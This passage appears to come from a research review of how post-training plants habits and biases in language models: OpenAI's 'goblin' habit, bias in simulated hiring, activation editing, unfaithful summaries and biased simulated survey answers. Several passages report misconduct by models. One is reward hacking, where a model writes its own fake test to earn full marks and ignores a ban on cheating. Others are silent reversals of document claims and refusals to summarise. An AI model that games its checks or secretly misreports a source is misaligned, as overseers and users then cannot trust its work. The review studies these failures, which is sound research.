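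It also complicates the logic of inoculation prompting, which relies on a trait staying tied to the prompt used in training.

### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblins in two small open models to study why only some habits spread. They fine-tuned the models on example answers instead of using reinforcement learning. To produce the answers, they gave a Qwen model the opening line of the Nerdy prompt and told it to mention a goblin every time. They then trained models on these answers without that instruction, under one of 15 other system prompts. This is close to context distillation with separate templates for teacher and student.

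How far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the prompt used in training. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. A Llama model did so in 60.1% and 50.5%. But when the researchers trained a model under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with that line than with other prompts, so the habit hardly spread.

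Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's default persona, the assistant it presents when it has no special instructions. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's average internal state. Habits tended to spread more widely when they were trained under prompts that left the model closer to its default state. Across four habits, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how narrowly the habit spread averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

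By this reasoning, goblins rewarded under the Nerdy prompt should mostly have stayed there. A second experiment suggests why they might not have. The researchers trained a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then trained it again under one of three other prompts. The average rates were:

| Training | Goblin mentions with the second prompt | Goblin mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
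| First stage only, no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only, under the second prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Once the habit was part of the model's default behaviour, more training under a special prompt strengthened it everywhere. Training on a different habit in the first stage also made later habits spread more widely, though the size of the effect varied. ChatGPT's models go through many rounds of training, so something similar may have happened with the Nerdy reward, but this is a guess because reinforcement learning may spread habits differently from imitation.

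### From rewarded answers to training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have passed the habit of mentioning goblins from one model to the next. It begins with reinforcement learning, where the model writes many responses and the playful ones earn high rewards. Some of those happen to mention goblins. Training makes such responses more likely, so the model mentions goblins more often.

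The next part resembles off-policy distillation. OpenAI uses some of the model's responses as fine-tuning examples, so a model learns from text that it or an earlier model wrote. If OpenAI collected responses written under the Nerdy prompt and trained on them without the prompt, this would be context distillation, and it would directly train the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversations as often as it did under the prompt. OpenAI does not say whether it did this.

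Copying alone would preserve the share of answers that mention goblins, so that share can rise only if some step favours them. Suppose a developer chooses highly rated answers as training examples, and an answer with a goblin is twice as likely to be chosen as one without. If 2% of answers mentioned goblins at first, the share would be 3.9% after one round of selection and training, 7.5% after two and 14% after three. Further reinforcement learning between rounds would have a similar effect.

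A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", so there is direct evidence for at least this part of the loop. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from the fine-tuning data and how much came directly from the reward.

### Three repairs and a ban

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. This removed the prompt that had produced most of the goblin mentions but left the model's weights unchanged. Removing the prompt was not enough to keep the creatures out of GPT-5.5. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model, but it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy prompt.

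The other two repairs changed the training. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered training examples containing creature words. The filter depended on knowing which words to look for. A wider search added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The owl experiments suggest another weakness in the filter, because a student model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it, at least when it shares a base model with the teacher. Removing the reward is the more basic repair because it stops training from favouring the habit.

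Both came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends the ban to all other animals and creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request (Willison, 2026). The instruction became public because OpenAI had posted the file containing it on GitHub, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported. The prompts for earlier models in the same file had no such ban, according to Slashdot.

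OpenAI's report gives no rate of creature mentions in Codex with or without the instruction. It does include a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, so users could compare the two themselves. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot, since companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible. That is a reasonable inference about why OpenAI needed the ban, but it doesn't show how well the ban worked.

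The report also ends with GPT-5.5, so it cannot show whether removing the reward and filtering the data kept the habit out of later models, which would be the real test of the permanent repairs.

### How well a prohibition holds

Zhao and colleagues tested their goblin models with more than a dozen prompts, one of which was the Codex ban almost word for word. They report only the average across those prompts, so the ban's own effect is unknown. Two of their other experiments come closer to showing it, but with conflicting results.

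In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. A prompt telling it to refuse such requests cut the acceptance rate to 26.2%. The original model accepted none, with or without that prompt, so the instruction reversed about three quarters of the increase caused by training.

In the other, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming problems with flawed scoring, which let it earn full marks by supplying its own fake test instead of solving the problem. After training, it cheated this way in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly told it not to cheat, so the prohibition made no visible difference.

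The goblin ban is probably easier for a model to follow than the ban on cheating, because it lists the words to avoid, while a model told not to cheat has to recognise that what it is doing counts as cheating. But the second experiment suggests that even a clear instruction may not override a habit that training has rewarded.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain a habit during training, so that no later ban is necessary. It adds a penalty for changing how the model behaves without a system prompt:

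Loss = −log q(y | x, C) + KL( p(y|x) || q(y|x) )

Here C is the training prompt, q is the model in training and p is the same model before training. The first term trains the habit under the prompt, and the second keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were before training.

When the researchers trained the models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama. Mentions under the training prompt stayed above 60%. A version of the penalty for reinforcement learning reduced cheating on the programming problems to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, including the training prompt. Under the training prompt, the model still solved 44.2% of the problems, compared with 45.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 38.0% before reinforcement learning.

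A penalty like this might have kept the Nerdy reward from affecting ordinary conversations. It would have been less useful once the goblin references were established, because it preserves the starting model's existing behaviour, including its verbal habits.

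## Anti-bias instructions in simulated hiring

Researchers have measured the effects of instructions against race and gender bias far more closely than those of OpenAI's patches for flattery and goblins, mostly in simulated hiring. They give a model copies of a résumé that differ only in the applicant's name or pronouns, and compare its decisions. In 2023, two early studies, led by Alex Tamkin and Akshaj Kumar Veldanda, found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most of the gap between groups.

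*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated these tests with the kind of detail a real employer's prompt would contain, and the gaps came back.

### The same résumés with a company description

Karvonen and Marks gave up to 120 real information technology résumés names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The model decided whether to interview each candidate, and the researchers measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups.

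Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The first reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. The second, from Tamkin's study, forbade discrimination both against and in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. The third asked the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of fair hiring in several paragraphs.

In the simple test, the prompt contained little else besides the résumé. The realistic versions added a company's name and text about its culture from its careers page, and some also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. For three commercial models, the average gaps in favour of Black candidates were:

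| Model | Simple test | Meta's description | Meta's description, with written reasoning | The same, with the top-10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 1.1 points | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The Claude figures come from version 4 in the first two columns and version 3.5 in the others. In the third column, GPT-4o favoured Black candidates under all four instructions, although Karvonen and Marks describe that column as showing no measurable bias.

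Whenever the added detail produced a clear bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gender gap was usually smaller than the racial gap, but not always. With written reasoning, the top-10% rule and the legal reminder, GPT-4o accepted 34.7% of the women and 21.6% of the men.

No instruction worked best for every model. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, favoured Black candidates by 4 points under the instruction that forbade discrimination in both directions, and by 13 to 15 points under the others. But Gemini's gap was 10.8 points when discrimination was forbidden in both directions, twice as large as when it was told to check for hidden assumptions.

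Meta's careers page praised diversity, which might have prompted the model to favour some groups, but Karvonen and Marks found gaps of similar size after deleting that part. Another proposed explanation is that preference training overcorrects for older biases against women and minorities.

The published results include no realistic test without an anti-bias instruction, so they show how much bias remained but not how much the instructions removed, or whether an instruction sometimes increased bias.

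### Closer decisions leave more room for bias

Part of the increase may come from how hard the decisions were. In the simple test, Mistral accepted more than 80% of candidates, and a model that accepts nearly everyone can't favour one group by much. With Meta's description, it accepted 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates. The gap between the groups grew nearly sixfold in percentage points, but only about threefold in log-odds, from 0.17 to 0.49.

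The same explanation fits the changes when models wrote out their reasoning. Gemini then accepted more than 80% of candidates, and its bias almost disappeared. The top-10% rule cut its acceptance rate to about half or less, and the bias returned. But acceptance rates can't explain everything, because GPT-4o accepted only about 75% of candidates in the simple test and still showed almost no gap.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, varied the difficulty of a hiring decision. They asked GPT-4o to choose the best of several job candidates and added a misleading cue, such as a chief executive's recommendation, to a weaker candidate. The cue cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5% when the weaker candidates missed one of three job criteria, but accuracy stayed at about 99% when they missed two. A bias test made up of easy decisions can therefore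 make an anti-bias instruction look more effective than it is.

### Colleges instead of names

Employers often remove names before screening, so Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised résumés. They added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, to suggest a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory, nearby universities of broadly comparable standing, to suggest a White one.

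When the prompt included Meta's description, Mistral and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 both favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. Two other Gemma models favoured them by less than 3 points. A college can signal things other than race, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that models could infer ethnicity from just the languages listed on anonymised résumés in Singapore, and that hobbies and activities helped them infer gender.

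Removing names can work better than telling a model to ignore them. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models Japanese résumés to score from 1 to 10. Women's names raised the score by an average of 0.16 points. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, and one Llama model's bias rose slightly. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gender effect. However, the placeholder that replaced the name apparently triggered GPT-4o's content filter, and the model refused 42% of requests.

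### Reasoning that never mentions race

An employer may not be able to detect the bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, first by keyword and then by having GPT-4o read it. They found none, even in conditions where interview rates clearly differed.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet, which has training in extended reasoning, accepted Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the applicant's identity for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One of these résumés described a military technician with 20 years of experience and appeared under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Claude judged Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Baker, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

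Each explanation would look reasonable on its own, so an auditor has to run both versions and compare the decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search of this kind for factors that change a model's decisions on jobs, loans or university places but do not appear in its reasoning.

### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias using directions in the model's activations, without changing the weights or the prompt. Their method, affine concept editing, came from Thomas Marshall and colleagues, who had used it to study refusals.

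It starts with short artificial scenarios, such as credit decisions, that state or imply a person's race and gender. At each layer, the researchers subtract one group's average internal state from the other's, divide each component by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender. The midpoint between the groups on each direction is:

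b = ½ × ( r₁ · u + r₂ · u )

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' average internal states. While the model reads a résumé, the method replaces each internal state v with:

v′ = v − (v · u_race − b_race) × u_race − (v · u_gender − b_gender) × u_gender

Suppose White applicants average 11 on the race direction and Black applicants average 9. The edit moves a candidate at 10.8 down by 0.8 and one at 9.1 up by 0.9, so both end at 10. It applies at every layer and every token, and leaves the rest of the internal state essentially unchanged.

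A simpler method sets the position to zero, but this stopped the Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers. In the example, zero would be far from any value the model normally produces.

The table gives the average race gap before and after the edit. A minus sign means that the model favoured White candidates.

| Model | Names, Meta's description | Colleges, Meta's description | Names, General Motors and top-10% rule |
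|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 to −0.5 | 2.3 to 0.3 | 5.3 to 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 to 0.2 | 7.6 to −2.1 | 5.3 to −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 to 0.5 | 2.6 to 1.0 | 2.5 to 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 to −0.6 | 7.6 to −1.0 | 5.7 to 0.2 |

The average race and gender gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The gaps under individual instructions were sometimes larger, up to 5.4 points. The college results are the best evidence that the bias in that test concerned race, because the directions came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges.

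The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one.

The edit also changed how many candidates got interviews. In the realistic test, the smaller Gemma 3 model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't be the whole explanation. Under the legal reminder, the Gemma model accepted 43% of White and 56% of Black candidates before the edit, and 72% and 73% after it. Both rates ended well above the original 56%, so the edit also made the model more lenient. An employer would have to reset the model's standard for an interview.

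The method requires access to a model's internal state, which customers of closed models don't have. They can only change the prompt or remove information from the résumé.

### Bias that keeps its pattern under a corrective prompt

Researchers at Apple studied the problem outside hiring. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which worker the pronoun meant. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it with a male pronoun than with a female one, then averaged the size of these differences. A score of 0% means no bias. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

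| Prompt | Bias | Accuracy on unambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| With an anti-bias instruction | 25.8% | 94.2% |
| Asking the model to explain stereotypes first | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Asking first with neutral placeholders | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| Stating that most people in each job defy the stereotype | 9.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary instruction removed only about 2 points of bias. The last two methods did much better on this model, but neither worked reliably on the other models. The last method adds a false claim, such as that most flutists are men, which partly reverses the stereotype instead of teaching the model to ignore it.

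Sivakumar and colleagues emphasise that a model's biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher across occupations. Correlation measures whether the pattern across occupations stayed the same, so it can be high even if the bias shrank. If a prompt halved every occupation's bias, the correlation would be exactly 1. For Llama 3 70B, putting the sentence into a multiple-choice question cut the bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation was still 0.94.

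### When a corrective prompt makes the gap larger

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two corrective prompts in simulated hiring, using models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. One prompt asked the model to explain its answer, and the other told it to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion by judging candidates fairly. Neither consistently reduced bias, and sometimes the bias was greater than with the basic prompt. With one of the corrective prompts, a Llama 2 model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

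Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias by statistical significance, which depends partly on how many answers they collected, so their comparison of prompts is approximate.

They also found that most models preferred to hire women but recommended paying them less. A newer study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found that five models all gave men salary estimates 1% to 2.8% higher. Some of this gap came from differences in how the two versions described the applicant. An instruction that merely pushed a model away from favouring women might therefore make its interview decisions fairer and its salary advice worse.

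### Corrective prompts compared with fine-tuning

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) compares a corrective prompt with fine-tuning. It uses 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in standard American English. Models rated each tweet for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and generally rated the African-American version less favourably. A model may therefore favour applicants with Black names but still rate text in this dialect less favourably.

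The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the African-American version the ratings it had originally given the standard one. This resembles consistency training, with dialect in place of the user's opinion. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the bias shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. Rating the two versions side by side generally made dialect bias worse, and fine-tuning had mixed results there too. Instructing the model to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the effect varied more with the wording and from run to run.

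Prompting worked well in a test by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, who planted biasing cues such as a famous brand or a false endorsement. They warned GPT-4o about such cues and measured how often its choice stayed the same after they added one. The warning raised this rate by 3.5 to 12 percentage points. For a fake endorsement of a job candidate, the rate rose from 86% to 97%.

They also fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on 50 recruitment examples with written explanations. Accuracy when a cue was present rose by up to 15 points, but the rate of unchanged choices shifted by between −5 and +6 points. Fine-tuning produced the larger gain in accuracy for some cues, but the two methods were tested on different models, so we can't tell from these results which works better.

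### Equal approval rates over unequal internals

A model may also pass a bias test while still holding the relevant information internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names.

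Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a peak just before the last layer, then nearly vanished in the last. Even at its peak, it was only about 1% of the size of the model's internal state. To test whether it could affect decisions, the researchers added it to the internal state for applicants with White names whom the model had approved. Adding it in the middle layers reversed nearly all the approvals. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect.

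These additions show that the model still carries information about race and could use it, but not that race influences ordinary decisions, because they were up to 40 times the natural difference. The effect was also lopsided, since pushing rejected Black applicants towards the White average rarely led to approval. In a Qwen model, decisions about applicants with Black names flipped most easily.

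A prompt could also bring out the bias. Tripathy and Buckmann used another model to search for instructions that would lower loan approvals for Black applicants without mentioning race. The most effective instruction was to favour applicants whose name and region resembled those of past successful borrowers. The model then approved 37.6% of White applicants and 10% of Black applicants. The weakest of the four searches produced a gap of only about 2 points. The same Gemma model favoured Black job candidates by 10 points when its prompt included Meta's description, so the surrounding text can determine the direction of the bias as well as its size.

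### When an instruction is enough

An instruction to ignore information is most likely to work when the model can recognise what to ignore and the right choice is fairly clear without that information. A model can discount a false endorsement because it is a separate phrase. Race and gender are harder to ignore because names, colleges, hobbies and dialect can all signal them. If a model doesn't identify race as a reason for its decision, telling it not to use race may have little effect.

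A longer prompt makes an anti-bias instruction less reliable. It can add signals, and it can make the employer's standards stricter, so that more candidates are close to the cut-off and a small preference decides more cases. The instruction also competes with more text. Karvonen and Marks argue that there are too many possible combinations of job, company and résumé to find wording that works for all of them. An employer can still test an instruction with the full prompt it intends to use, on candidates near the cut-off, and repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

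A developer who wants to distil an anti-bias instruction also needs realistic prompts, because a student trained only on the simple test might still be biased when the prompt includes a company description. Even with realistic prompts, the student would inherit the remaining gap, which was almost 12 points for Mistral. An edited model could be a better teacher because its gap is much smaller, but none of these studies tried to distil one.

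## Instructions against biases from post-training in summaries and survey answers

The hiring experiments tested finished models, so they could not show which stage of training had produced the bias. Two studies from 2026 come closer for other biases by comparing versions of a model from different points in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Both then test whether a prompt can undo the bias.

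### Two versions of the same document

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents in one sentence. One document might report a study that concluded infants should sleep on their stomachs. This is dangerous advice, but a faithful summary still has to give the study's conclusion. The researchers found that models often softened such claims, refused to summarise them or reported the opposite. They call this alignment-induced unfaithfulness. It differs from hallucination, in which a model invents content, because the model changes or omits something the document contains.

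The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim, which each presents as the finding of a large study by many institutions. One version makes a claim that models normally accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other makes a claim that they normally reject. The measure of bias is:

FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the claim − share when it disagrees

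A summary counts as faithful if it repeats the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate note of disagreement. It counts as unfaithful if it changes "confirmed" to "claims", inserts a word like "falsely" or reverses the claim. Refusing to summarise also counts as unfaithful. A Qwen model classified the summaries, and its labels matched the majority vote of five people on all 100 summaries in a sample.

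The pairs distinguish bias from poor summarising. With the standard prompt, all 22 models and training versions faithfully summarised at least 94% of the claims they agreed with, but did 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points worse on claims they disagreed with. On contested questions of politics, history and science, where models have no firm view, the gap averaged about zero.

Models with similar gaps can behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points, but more than half of its unfaithful responses were refusals, which a user can see. On claims about health, science and social groups, it refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. One version of the open model Tulu-3 70B had a gap of 31.2 points and reversed 46.9% of the same claims without telling the user.

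### The gap at each stage of training

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 have released versions of these models from successive stages of post-training. The models first learn to imitate example answers, then go through DPO, and finally through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zahraei and colleagues measured the FaithGap after each stage, in percentage points:

| Model | After example answers | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
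|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and reinforcement learning did little to reduce it. In Tulu-3 70B, DPO cut faithful summaries of claims the model disagreed with from 92.9% to 65.5%, while summaries of claims it agreed with hardly changed. Silent reversals on safety topics rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The researchers write that DPO trained away the hedges that would have made the changes visible, but hedging was already rare before DPO and rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%.

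They suggest that DPO's preference pairs treated faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer. Their check only partly supports this. They took a reward model from the Tulu-3 project, which scores answers according to similar preferences, and had it compare faithful and unfaithful responses written from templates. It preferred the faithful response in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on contested questions. It preferred the unfaithful response in most pairs only when the claim was a plain factual error, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. When the responses were written by models instead, it showed no significant preference on safety topics.

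The researchers also repeated Tulu-3's post-training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without the safety examples. Leaving them out reduced the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety topics, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 on mathematics and plain facts. About four fifths of the gap on safety topics therefore remained without the safety data, although Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of the bias there. Training a model to give correct answers may account for much of the remaining gap, since it would also make the model less likely to repeat false mathematics.

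### An instruction to be faithful

The corrective prompt told models to "report ONLY what the document states", to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own, and to be strictly faithful. Zahraei and colleagues give overall results for 15 models. The median gain in faithful summaries of claims the models disagreed with was 8.8 points. Ten models improved. The researchers count the other five as worse, although one of these had the same overall score as before. Six of the results were:

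| Model | Faithful without the instruction | Faithful with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% |

A few sentences of instruction removed most of a bias that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had acquired in training. Even so, GPT-4o sometimes reversed a document's claim when given the instruction. For example, one document said that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, but GPT-4o summarised the study as finding "no empirical evidence" for this.

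The instruction was reasonable, but it made Gemma's summaries of stereotypes about social groups less faithful. The share of faithful summaries on these topics fell from 86.9% to 60.6%, a loss of about 74 out of 282. Without the instruction, Gemma often repeated the stereotype and added a separate note that it was wrong, which counts as faithful. The instruction ruled out such notes, and they disappeared. Gemma had written only about 60 summaries with notes across all topics, so losing the notes can explain most of the fall but not all of it. An instruction to report the claim and put any disagreement in a separate note might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one.

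Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse for several models. The gap for Llama 3.1 70B grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude faithfully summarized only 10.3% of the claims it disagreed with, compared with 42.4% of those it agreed with, because it often decided that the whole document was a parody or a fabrication. In about two thirds of its reasoning on the claims it disagreed with, Claude argued that the source was untrustworthy. GPT-4o's most common fault was to change the claim without saying so in its reasoning, much as the hiring models never mentioned race.

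Research on refusals suggests one reason why prompts have such uneven effects. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with system prompts that varied in safety priorities and level of detail. It measured how readily each model refused separately from how well its refusals distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. More detailed prompts made models readier to refuse but did not reliably make them better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The average change from vague to the most detailed prompts corresponds roughly to refusals rising from 75% to 80% of unsafe requests and from 5% to 6% of safe ones.

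An instruction to be faithful may work similarly, by making a model more likely to repeat any claim. That would suit a tool that only summarises, but it would be riskier in a general assistant, which has to recognise when a user is asking for advice and needs a warning.

### Retraining on rebuilt preference pairs

Zahraei and colleagues also tried to correct the bias in the weights. They returned to the version of Tulu-3 8B from before DPO and repeated that stage with 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a claim the model would reject, and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one. They tested the result without a system prompt, which is why the starting figure differs from the 26.1 points above:

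| Version of Tulu-3 8B | Faithful when it disagrees | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 88.4% | 6.3 points |
| After ordinary DPO | 74.1% | 21.6 points |
| After DPO with the new pairs | 86.7% | 10.7 points |

Prompting the ordinary DPO version with the faithfulness instruction raised its share of faithful summaries only from 74.1% to 75.9%, so retraining worked much better than prompting for this model. Training on the new pairs avoided most of the increase in bias that ordinary DPO had caused, but the gap still ended slightly higher than before DPO.

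The researchers did not test the retrained model's general ability or safety. Ordinary DPO is meant to improve both, so a developer who replaced its preference pairs might lose some of that improvement. Removing an activation direction, much as in the hiring experiments, also made 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries faithful, but the test was small and hand-picked.

### When a summary should repeat a harmful claim

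Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where a model is asked to report what a source claims. A model should warn someone who asks whether to drink bleach, but if that person asks for a summary of a document that recommends drinking it, the summary should include the recommendation. If a moderator screened posts using a model's summaries and the model reversed the dangerous advice in them, the moderator would approve posts that should be removed.

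On the other hand, somebody may read only the one-sentence summary, and a faithful summary can spread a false claim. The test documents also describe studies that never took place, so writing that such a study "claims" a result, instead of "confirms" it, could be good judgement. Yet the FaithGap counts this the same as reporting the opposite result. A refusal leaves the user without a summary but does not mislead them. Silently reversing the claim is much harder to defend, because the user is left with a false belief about the document and has no way to notice. Repeating the claim with a separate warning avoids both problems, and the FaithGap does not penalise it.

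This distinction matters more for ordinary text. The researchers had seven models summarise 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With the standard prompt, 37% to 46% of the summaries counted as unfaithful, but most of these only softened the claim. Across all tests on these posts, including those with prompts asking for reasoning, the models silently reversed a claim in 2 of 4,592 responses. A post is often only someone's claim, so a summary that describes it as a claim may be accurate. The posts also had no matching versions that the models agreed with, so it is unclear how much of the softening came from disagreement.

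### Models that stand in for survey respondents

Social scientists increasingly use models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and repeat this for thousands of people. For this to work, the model has to reproduce unkind and unpopular opinions as often as people hold them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how well models do this. They took 406 questions from three large surveys and an international study of decisions about risk. They gave the models profiles of real respondents and compared the simulated answers with the human ones. Each question measured one of six traits: giving socially approved answers, avoiding harm, helping others, interpreting people's motives kindly, expecting fairness, or softening negative emotions. The researchers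 call a lean towards the kinder or safer answer benevolence bias, and they calculate it as:

Bias = sum over options i of (i/N) × (F_i − G_i)

Here N is the number of options, which are ordered from least to most benevolent. F_i is the share of simulated respondents who choose option i, and G_i is the share of real respondents who do. If 80% of simulated respondents and 70% of real ones choose the more benevolent of two options, the bias is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

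All 23 models in the results gave more socially approved answers than people did, and all but one were more averse to harm. The average bias was about 0.06 for social approval and 0.07 for harm, equivalent to a shift of 12 to 14 percentage points on a two-option question. The average shifts for the other four traits were much smaller, and many models scored below people on them. Some of the difference could come from wording, because people answered the original survey questions, while the models answered versions that another model had rewritten to stand alone.

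To find where the bias came from, Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from before post-training with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning increased the average bias at four of the five sizes tested, most at 32 billion parameters, and slightly reduced it at 3 billion. This suggests that post-training is a source of the bias in one family of models, but does not show whether imitation or preference training was responsible.

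Post-training can also distort simulated surveys by making answers too uniform. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. Instruction tuning improved the models' predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them where opinions were divided. A correction that only moves the average answer back to the human average would leave the answers too uniform.

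### Prompts that change the size of the bias

Li and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini. Translating the questions into Chinese made the bias larger or smaller, depending on the model and the trait, but never reversed it. The bias was greatest when a model answered as itself, smaller when it played the respondent, and smallest when it predicted what the respondent would choose. It remained positive on average in all three cases.

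The models also showed less bias when the researchers showed them their first answer and asked whether it reflected the person's background or the model's own preference. They revised many of their most benevolent answers but remained more benevolent than humans. Extended reasoning also partly reduced the bias in three models, whereas in the summaries it often made the bias worse. Changing how randomly the models picked their answers made almost no difference.

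*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025), a smaller study, shows that some prompts can increase the bias. It used questions from an American election survey to measure how far models leaned towards the socially approved answer compared with people. Neutral wording in the third person, such as asking how "this respondent" would assess a policy, reduced the average size of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini and a small Llama model but increased it for a larger Llama model. Only the small Llama model's reduction was consistent enough across questions to rule out chance.

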